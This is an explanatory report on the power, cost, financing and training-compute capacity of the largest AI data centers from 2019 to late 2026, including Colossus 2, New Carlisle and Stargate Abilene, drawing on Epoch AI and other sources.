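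## How much electrical power do these machines need?

The largest AI data centers can now draw more than a gigawatt, about a hundred times as much as Summit needed in 2019. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading machines' power needs roughly doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. Performance grew faster than power because each new generation of chips did more calculations per watt.

### From Summit to the gigawatt sites

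The table gives each machine's maximum power. The values up to March 2025 come from Pilz and colleagues, and the later IT values come from Epoch AI. The facility values for 2026 are the IT values multiplied by Epoch AI's default peak PUE, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the other two owners.

| Date | Machine | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Summit | not given | 13 MW |
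| June 2022 | Frontier | not given | 40 MW |
| June 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 cluster | not given | 40 MW |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | not given | about 300 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW |
| November 2026 | Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW |

Summit did not have the highest power needs in 2019, since the older and slower Tianhe-2 in China needed 24 megawatts.

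Colossus 1 can draw up to 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 American households use on average. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Both comparisons make the machine look somewhat larger than it is because they compare its maximum power with an average.

### Why power grew more slowly than performance

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the power needs of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2. Energy efficiency, which they define as peak 16-bit performance per watt of facility power, grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (1.25 to 1.43). The power needed for a given level of performance therefore fell by about 25 percent a year. For example, Frontier and Meta's Llama 3 cluster both needed about 40 megawatts, but Meta's machine, which opened two years later, had 1.7 times the 16-bit performance.

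Power equals performance divided by performance per watt, so its growth should equal the performance growth of 2.54 divided by the efficiency growth of 1.34. That gives 1.90, slightly less than the 1.95 that the researchers found directly. The gap probably arises because they fitted each trend separately and had no power figure for some machines, such as OceanLight.

The growth in power also has two parts, more chips and more power per chip. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.60 a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 a year for power per chip. NVIDIA's specifications show the same rate, with maximum power rising from 300 watts for the V100 of 2017 to 700 watts for the H100 of 2022, a factor of about 1.2 a year.

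Better chips account for nearly all of the efficiency gain. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, or 5.8 over six years. The fall in PUE that Pilz and colleagues assume, from 1.22 to 1.10, would raise efficiency by only 11 percent over the same period. Better cooling can add little more, because even an ideal PUE of 1.0 would save only another 9 percent of power.

The power formula uses one overhead factor for all chips, so the data can't show savings in networks or other equipment. But the chips' specifications support the conclusion, since an H100 can do 3.4 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as a V100.

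The published growth rate for power may be slightly too high. The figure of 13 megawatts for Summit probably came from its owner, since the chip-count formula would give about 20. With 20 megawatts for Summit, the increase to Colossus 1 would be 15-fold instead of 23-fold. Other early figures may also be too low relative to the formula, because most of the leading machines in 2019 were public, and public owners' figures for El Capitan and JUPITER were well below the formula's results.

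Colossus 2 was far above the trends in both computing performance and power, but it was about as efficient as they implied. Pilz and colleagues projected that the trends would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 megawatts in June 2026, and one gigawatt a year later. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had more than twice the projected performance and power.

### Capacity, consumption and the one-gigawatt mark

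A site's power capacity is the most it can draw, and its consumption is what it actually draws. Cooling equipment, turbines and grid connections have to handle the maximum, while how much fuel or electricity the site uses depends on consumption. IT power and facility power are both measures of capacity.

The same site can therefore be above or below a gigawatt, depending on what is measured. The table shows Colossus 2 in mid-June 2026, with Epoch AI's figures for the servers and IT equipment and Cleanview's for the turbines.

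| Measure | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| GPU servers alone | about 830 MW |
| IT power | 946 MW |
| Facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4 | about 1,320 MW |
| Average consumption, if 60–80 percent of facility power | about 790–1,060 MW |
| Capacity of the gas turbines, in mid-May | about 1,300 MW |

The choice of measure also changes which site is largest. In Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site has the most IT power, followed by Colossus 2 and Abilene. Colossus 2 would be first by facility power, because Epoch AI assumes Amazon's sites need less electricity for cooling. Power is a poor guide to computing capacity, because the NVIDIA chips at Colossus 2 provide about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide about 790.

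That ranking still uses the June figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimate for late November, 1.475 million H100-equivalents, implies about 1,250 megawatts of IT power if the added chips are as efficient as the earlier ones. Colossus 2 would then be first by either measure, but its lead over New Carlisle in IT power would be about 20 percent, well within the error of such estimates.

Announcements that quote planned capacity can add to the confusion. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, more than any other site in its database. That is about six times Epoch AI's estimate for the building that opened there in April 2026.

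### Did Colossus 2 reach one gigawatt in January 2026?

In mid-January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had become the first AI training cluster to reach one gigawatt. xAI planned to reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster*.

Epoch AI disputed the claim on 19 January. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 GPUs at full power even in winter. It expected the site to reach one gigawatt in May.

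Each GPU needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including overheads, so 550,000 GPUs need about 1,150 megawatts of IT power. Cooling capacity of 350 megawatts is enough for fewer than 170,000 GPUs.

Even that cooling was more than the chips needed at the time. According to Epoch AI's later account, which draws on SpaceX's stock market filing, only 110,000 GPUs were operating on 13 January. Together they had the computing performance of 278,000 H100s and needed 239 megawatts of IT power, or about 335 megawatts for the whole facility. Satellite images from that day showed one large array of dry coolers almost complete and two more under construction.

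The site's electricity supply is separate evidence against the one-gigawatt claim. Colossus 2 had no grid connection in January, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* put its generating capacity that month at 0.4 gigawatts. Batteries could have raised the output briefly, but they couldn't have sustained a gigawatt. Colossus 1 needed at most about 0.5 gigawatts, so the two sites together would still have been below one gigawatt.

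Colossus 2's facility power passed one gigawatt between early April, when it was about 690 megawatts, and mid-June. Epoch AI's forecast of May was therefore about right, and Musk's announcement came three to five months too early. The IT equipment alone took longer to reach that level. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk said on 25 September that 550,000 GPUs were working at the site, the same number the company had advertised in January.

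xAI does not appear to have answered Epoch AI's analysis directly. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, repeated the general claim on 1 June in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It called itself the "first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

SpaceX's own figures make the "gigawatt-scale" claim hard to accept for Colossus 2 alone. Epoch AI quotes the company as saying that the first two groups of chips there had 430 megawatts of "compute power" and that the next expansion would add more than 400. The claim fits these figures only if "gigawatt-scale" is used loosely or if SpaceX also counted Colossus 1. The two sites together probably had just over a gigawatt of facility power by April, but they are separate data centers.

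### Where the electricity comes from

Companies connect their data centers to the grid, build power plants next to them, or both. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that natural gas is popular because it is fairly cheap, available at all hours and quick to install. Diesel generators mostly serve as backup. American sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face strict permit rules, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within a few hours.

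Abilene started with on-site gas turbines. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* (2026), it now uses both on-site gas and grid power, some of which comes from local wind farms. The developer of another Stargate campus, in nearby Shackelford County, plans to run it on its own gas plant.

Colossus 2 ran for more than a year without grid power. xAI put its turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been a way to get faster approval. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that analysts had counted 89 turbines with a combined capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts, along with 1,377 Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. The turbines' capacity is well above what the data center can draw. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, and SpaceX is also adding buildings.

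Many of these turbines are temporary. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) describes a long dispute over them. In February, environmental and civil rights groups announced plans to sue over 27 turbines that they said had no permit. In July, reports emerged that the company had agreed to remove 69 turbines within a year. In November, after campaigners appealed, Mississippi's regulators upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines.

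The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional electric utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid at the end of November. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but Skidmore notes that TVA did not confirm this or say how much power was available immediately. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA's last documented approval gave the amount only as "above 100 MW". The added power could therefore be much less than Musk's figure, at least at first.

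### Why training makes the load swing

An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times, so its total power use changes slowly. In a large training run, the chips use much less power while they exchange corrections after each step. They all start the exchange at nearly the same moment, so the whole machine's power use drops and then jumps back up.

Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA used data from production systems to document these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the swings, large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. This happens every few seconds at the end of a training step, and every few minutes, often unpredictably, when the system saves a copy of the model or a part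 fails.

Meta observed such swings when it trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 H100s. Its paper on the model reports that power use changed suddenly by tens of megawatts when all the chips waited for one another or for the system to save the model. The chips and their servers could draw about 23 megawatts, so these swings would have involved most of the load.

Power swings grow with the size of the training run. For example, 100,000 GB200 GPUs need about 209 megawatts of IT power. A drop of 80 to 95 percent would cut the load by 170 to 200 megawatts almost at once.

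These cycles are one reason why average consumption is below capacity. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the calculation phase typically takes 55 to 80 percent of each step. If power fell by 80 to 95 percent for the rest of the step, the average would be between 57 and 84 percent of the maximum. Epoch AI gives a similar range, 60 to 80 percent, for data centers in general, although that also covers chips that are idle or answering users' requests.

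Sudden swings in power demand are especially difficult to handle at a site that generates its own electricity. A gas turbine needs time to adjust its fuel supply, so it speeds up when the load falls suddenly and slows down when the load returns. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the swings make it difficult to rely on simple gas turbines alone and often require a mix of power sources. Batteries help because they can absorb or release power almost instantly.

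A large grid spreads the change across many generators, but Microsoft warns that the frequency of the swings can still match critical frequencies in the grid and physically damage equipment. Utilities therefore limit how many megawatts a data center may add or drop per second and how far its power may fluctuate over short periods. Spreading a training run over several campuses would not remove the problem, because *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) predicts that their power use would rise and fall together.

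Chip makers have started to build power smoothing into their hardware. NVIDIA says that the power supplies in its GB300 servers store enough energy to reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30 percent. Operators can also set its GB200 chips to change their power use gradually or to keep it above a minimum while idle. The minimum steadies the load but raises consumption, since the chips use electricity without doing useful work.

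## What do these machines cost, and who can pay for them?

The hardware of the leading AI supercomputer cost about \$200 million in 2019 and \$7 billion in early 2025. The largest sites of late 2026 probably hold \$20–35 billion of hardware each, and their buildings and power equipment add almost half that amount. Running such a site for a year, including electricity, costs about 2 percent of what it cost to build. Few companies can pay these sums from their own earnings, so most AI developers rent their machines, and lenders increasingly help pay for them.

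### Hardware cost since 2019

The table shows hardware costs from Pilz and colleagues in 2025 dollars. The last two columns show those costs divided by each machine's 16-bit performance and by its facility power.

| Date | Leading machine | Hardware cost | Per H100-equivalent (16-bit) | Per megawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | \$200 million | \$57,000 | \$15 million |
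| June 2022 | Frontier | \$600 million | \$41,000 | \$15 million |
| June 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 cluster | \$900 million | \$37,000 | \$23 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | \$7 billion | \$35,000 | \$23 million |

Among the top ten machines, hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.1. The cost of any single machine is much less certain.

The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so the hardware cost per chip grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Performance grew faster than cost, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance every year. The table shows a smaller gain because of Summit's government discount. Under the standard price formula, Summit would cost about \$155,000 per H100-equivalent, more than four times as much as Colossus 1.

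Government spending on single machines did not keep up with company spending. El Capitan cost about as much as the older Frontier and less than a tenth as much as Colossus 1.

### Cost per gigawatt

Hardware cost and power needs grew at almost the same rate, so the hardware cost per watt changed little. Epoch AI found a similarly flat trend for AI chips in general, so its cost model assumes the same capital cost for all sites, \$38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, \$26 billion is for hardware and \$12 billion is for construction, including land.

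The older machines fit this rate well. Colossus 1 and Meta's Llama 3 cluster each cost about \$25 million per megawatt of IT power, which excludes cooling and conversion losses. Those estimates use H100 prices, while the newer model uses Epoch AI's figures for GB200 servers, which come from SemiAnalysis. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier estimates of \$10 billion and \$11.7 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, slightly below Epoch AI's \$12 billion.

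In November 2025, Epoch AI published a higher figure of \$44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes equipment such as the network switches between servers. IT power includes this equipment and is about 1.14 times as large. Dividing \$44 billion by 1.14 gives \$38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the two figures agree apart from rounding.

| Capital cost of one gigawatt of | Hardware | Construction | Total |
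|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | \$30 billion | \$14 billion | \$44 billion |
| IT power | \$26 billion | \$12 billion | \$38 billion |
| Facility power | about \$20 billion | about \$10 billion | about \$30 billion |

The cost per gigawatt is lowest when measured by facility power, because part of that power runs the cooling system instead of expensive servers. It ranges from about \$27 billion at a peak PUE of 1.4 to \$32 billion at 1.2.

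### New Carlisle and its rivals

Amazon's New Carlisle site had an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. At \$26 billion per gigawatt, its hardware cost about \$27 billion. Construction at \$12 billion per gigawatt adds \$12 billion, for a total of about \$39 billion. The same calculation for the two sites with the most computing capacity gives these results:

| Site, November 2026 | IT power | Hardware | Construction | Capital cost |
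|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 1,250 MW | \$33 billion | \$15 billion | \$48 billion |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | \$27 billion | \$12 billion | \$39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | \$21 billion | \$10 billion | \$31 billion |

The cost estimate for New Carlisle is probably too high. It implies that Amazon paid about \$33,000 for each H100-equivalent, while the owner of Colossus 2 paid about \$22,000. The estimates differ because the model uses the same price per watt for every chip, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than NVIDIA's. Amazon would have had little reason to pay 50% more for the same performance, especially for chips it designs itself.

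The estimated construction cost of Colossus 2 may be too low. The rate used is for a site that takes its electricity from the grid, but SpaceXAI also needed gas turbines and batteries.

Even so, Colossus 2 was well above the earlier cost trend. Its hardware would have cost about \$25 billion at its June 2026 size of 946 megawatts, while Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated \$14 billion for that month's leading machine.

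### What a site costs per year

A site's capital cost has to be spread over several years before it can be compared with yearly costs such as electricity. Epoch AI does this with a capital recovery factor, the same calculation that turns a loan into equal yearly payments:

Yearly capital cost = up-front cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and n is the equipment's useful life in years. The factor comes to 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the buildings, which last longer. For one gigawatt of IT power, the yearly costs are roughly as follows:

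| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | \$26 billion × 0.24 | \$6.2 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | \$12 billion × 0.13 | \$1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 7.1 billion kWh × 8.34 cents | \$0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | remainder of operating costs | \$0.3 billion |

These rounded figures add up to \$8.7 billion, slightly more than Epoch AI's published total of \$8.5 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, operating costs are about \$0.9 billion of that total, and servers make up 60 percent.

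The electricity figure assumes that the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average and that cooling and power conversion add 14 percent. On these assumptions, electricity makes up only about 7 percent of the yearly cost.

A finished one-gigawatt site left idle for a month would still incur about \$650 million in capital costs, slightly more than a year's electricity. The cost of such delays helps explain why companies install their own gas turbines when a grid connection would take longer, even if the turbines' electricity costs more.

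The largest uncertainty is how long the chips remain useful. Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 corresponds to a useful life of a little over five years if the expected return is about 8 percent. The yearly cost of the site rises to about \$13 billion if the chips remain useful for three years and falls to about \$7 billion if they remain useful for seven. Electricity accounts for only about 5 to 8 percent of the yearly cost in these cases.

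A chip can lose most of its value long before it breaks, because newer chips do more work for the same money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If an old chip's value fell in proportion, it would be worth 30 percent of its purchase price after three years and 14 percent after five.

Demand can keep older chips in use. When Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the first H100s there had been running for about 20 months. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

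### The cost of a training run

A training run costs much less than the machine it runs on, because the machine can do other work afterward. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost \$800 million to buy, while the final training run cost \$40 million.

The lower figure includes electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The calculation assumes that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8 percent of the machine's value at the start of the run. The chips may already be worth less than their purchase price when the run begins.

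Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent \$490 million to train Grok 4 on Colossus 1, or about 7 percent of that machine's hardware cost. The estimate assumes a rental price of about \$2 per H100-hour and a run of about 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 51 days on all 200,000 chips. A second calculation, based on the hardware's loss of value and the electricity used, gives the same result.

The agreement between the two calculations supports the price per hour, but both use the same number of hours. Epoch AI inferred that number from xAI's often vague public statements, so the true cost could be quite different.

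The cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of \$1.50 to \$3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about \$390 million. The lowest values give \$130 million and the highest give \$1.2 billion, although these extreme combinations are unlikely.

Besides the final training run, developing a model requires paying for experiments, failed attempts and staff. OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the GPT-4.5 run would have been about 8 percent of that.

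*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* also estimated staff costs for four earlier models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff, including the company shares they received as pay, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 percent and energy for only 2 to 6 percent.

### How fast training costs have grown

The same paper found that the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This estimate covers 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Costs calculated from rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

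Both rates are higher than the 1.9 a year for the hardware cost of the leading machines. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that training runs lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so each run used more of a machine's life. This would more than explain the difference, since 1.9 times 1.4 is 2.7. The second is rising staff costs, but these can't explain the difference because the rate of 2.4 covers only hardware and energy.

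Longer runs can't be the whole explanation either, because the purchase cost of the hardware used for each model, which does not depend on the length of the run, also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The remaining difference probably comes from which machines and years each dataset covers. The data on model training start in 2016, when the largest models needed only small machines. The supercomputer data start in 2019, with expensive government machines that AI developers mostly did not use.

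Newer estimates of the growth rate disagree. As of November 2026, Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. It also reports that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Together these trends imply that costs grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year, close to the reported figure.

However, the most expensive known runs suggest slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's model data to show that the record cost rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or about 2.0 times a year. That would put the record at around \$400 million in mid-2026. Had it grown 2.4 times a year since GPT-4, it would have reached about \$740 million.

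The evidence doesn't show clearly whether training costs have risen faster or slower since 2023 than before. Only a few models have enough public information for a cost estimate, so a more expensive run could be missing from the record. GPT-4 may also have been unusually expensive for its time, which would make later growth look slower.

### Capital spending and revenue in 2026

The four largest American builders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, expected to spend \$720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The quarterly figures for the first three come from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, and Meta's is what remains after subtracting them from Fitzgerald's total.

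| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Spending in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | \$220 billion | \$77 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | \$195–205 billion | \$51 billion |
| Microsoft | \$170 billion | \$45 billion |
| Meta | \$135–145 billion | about \$36 billion |
| Total | \$720–740 billion | more than \$210 billion |

The third-quarter total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft had lowered its plan by \$5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity. These totals cover all capital spending, so dividing them by \$38 billion doesn't give the gigawatts of AI data centers the companies are building. Amazon can afford New Carlisle, however, because the site's estimated cost is less than a fifth of Amazon's spending for 2026, and Amazon spread the construction over more than one year.

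Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow had grown by 23 percent. On those trends, their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

Amazon's results fit the forecast. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about \$26 billion to \$1.2 billion in the 12 months to March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In the third quarter, Amazon spent \$7.6 billion more than its operations brought in. It still made a profit of \$20.7 billion that quarter because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

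The developers that rent the machines have much smaller revenues, though these are growing quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) was about \$9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than \$47 billion by May 2026. A one-gigawatt site would have cost more than four times the end-of-2025 figure.

Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At \$8.5 billion per gigawatt, a full year of spending at that rate would cover almost five gigawatts of IT power, but the actual capacity is probably smaller because cloud companies add a profit. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI committed to spending about \$50 billion on computing in 2026. That was about twice its annualized revenue in February.

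### How borrowed money pays for the sites

The large cloud companies increasingly raise money from investors. According to The Decoder, Alphabet raised \$85 billion by selling new shares, and Amazon sold bonds. The Italian regional news site LaC News24 puts bond sales by the same five companies at \$218 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (*Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). They also use large leases, which let them pay for capacity over time, according to FactSet (2026).

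AI developers with less cash need more complicated financing arrangements. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed nearly \$50 billion to chips and buildings for Anthropic. Anthropic had less than \$9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project in November 2025.

Investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed \$34.5 billion to finance chips for Anthropic. A company created for the deal borrows the money in stages, buys more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward the interest and the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips.

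Broadcom, a chip company that benefits when customers install more TPUs, guarantees part of the debt:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | \$6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | \$24 billion | 5.75 percent | yes |
| B | \$4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | no |

Holders of the B debt receive a higher rate because they have no guarantee and are repaid last. Broadcom's guarantee could be worth at most 2.75 points to A2 lenders, the full difference between the A2 and B rates, because part of that difference reflects A2's earlier repayment.

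If Anthropic's payments covered the whole debt over the five years, they would average \$6.9 billion a year before interest. That is equal to most of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but only about 15 percent of the May 2026 figure.

Separate companies borrowed another \$15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1,428 megawatts of IT power. That is \$10.6 million per megawatt, close to the \$12 million that Epoch AI assumes for construction in its model, although the loans may not cover the full cost. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

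At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf borrowed \$3.2 billion at 7.75 percent and promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent as each building is ready. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf in return for its guarantee.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier AI computing in the near term. The deals support this for a developer whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. They are weaker evidence of how lenders would judge Anthropic alone, because Broadcom guarantees 87 percent of the chip debt. The guarantees also mean that Broadcom and Google could lose money if their own customers fail to pay. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might have trouble paying just as the chips lost resale value and Broadcom's own sales declined.

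Specialized cloud companies that rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, face a similar risk. Large cloud companies signed leases with them that could be worth more than \$100 billion in the six months to March 2026, according to the BloombergNEF analysis *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026). The leases help neoclouds borrow for construction, but most last only five years, much less than the life of the sites. After that, the neoclouds will have to find new customers or accept lower rents if demand has weakened.

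## How large a training run can one machine carry out?

Colossus 2 could perform about 10²⁸ operations in a 100-day training run if the run used 8-bit numbers and the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed. That is about 20 times as many as in the largest training run with a published estimate, which produced xAI's Grok 4. Developers seldom use a whole site for one training run, because they also need chips for experiments and for answering users' requests.

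### Peak performance, utilization and duration

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run:

Training compute = peak performance × utilization × duration

In March 2025, Colossus 1 had a peak 16-bit performance of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds (2.0 × 10²⁰ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶). The table shows the same calculation for larger machines and for less favorable assumptions.

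| Machine | Precision | Peak FLOP/s | Utilization | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, March 2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 40% | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 8-bit | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 40% | 7.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 8-bit | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 25% | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about the size of Colossus 2 in mid-2026, seems to allow a run 11 times as large as Colossus 1 did. The switch to 8-bit numbers doubles the ratio, which is 5.5 at equal precision. Many developers still train in 16 bits. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that only one of the models they studied from two Chinese companies was trained in 8 bits.

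Outsiders can also calculate training compute from the model, without knowing anything about the machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and calculating the correction to that parameter takes about four more operations.

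Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its training computation, estimated as six times the product of these numbers, was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In theory, Colossus 2 could do that in under an hour, but a model this small couldn't keep that many chips busy.

### How fast training compute has grown

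OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. This compute had risen more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go.

That pace couldn't last, because computing was not getting cheaper nearly as fast. Epoch AI has estimated that each dollar spent on AI hardware buys 1.35 times as much computing every year. At that rate, training costs would have had to grow 8.5 times a year to sustain the pace, so a \$1 million run would have been followed four years later by one costing more than \$5 billion. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would quickly become unaffordable.

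The early growth also started from a low base. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, so researchers could increase training compute enormously just by using more chips, at a cost that was still small for a large company.

The slowdown came almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute of the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend implied about ten doublings. Later estimates, which cover longer periods and more models, are all much lower than OpenAI's:

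| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, published 2022 | 6.3 months | 3.7× |
| Sevilla and Roldan, 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives the 2022 rate, and Pilz and colleagues quote the rate for 2018–2024. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for the latest rate, which is therefore compatible with the 2018–2024 rate. The two may differ only because they cover different years.

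### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and lists it as the largest known run. To estimate the run's cost, Epoch AI assumed it used 246 million H100-hours. The two figures are consistent only if the chips averaged 57 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which would be unusually high, or 29 percent of their peak 8-bit speed. Both figures are based on vague statements by xAI, so the true compute could be well below or above the estimate.

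OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 was probably smaller. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

No estimate of training compute appears to have been published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or for the 2026 flagship models of Anthropic and Google. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, though that rate is an extrapolation for the most recent period. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about 40 days at 8-bit precision, but without disclosures it is impossible to tell whether anyone has carried out such a run.

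Even before then, the rate fit the largest models better than the most capable ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

### The tenfold gap between machines and runs

Pilz and colleagues compared the largest training runs with the machines that companies owned at the time. They divided each run's training compute by its duration and by 40 percent utilization, which gives the peak performance the run needed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times that performance.

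The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison uses each machine's performance at its fastest precision, which is 8 bits for an H100. If a run on H100s used 16-bit numbers, it had only half of that performance available, and a tenfold gap would have been fivefold. For runs of unknown length, the comparison also relies on durations estimated from the trend in other models.

The performance that the largest training runs needed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the performance of the largest company machines grew by a factor of 3.0. This difference is not statistically significant, since one this large would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. The rates may still have differed, and if both estimates were exact, the ratio of the machines' performance to what the runs needed would have halved in six years.

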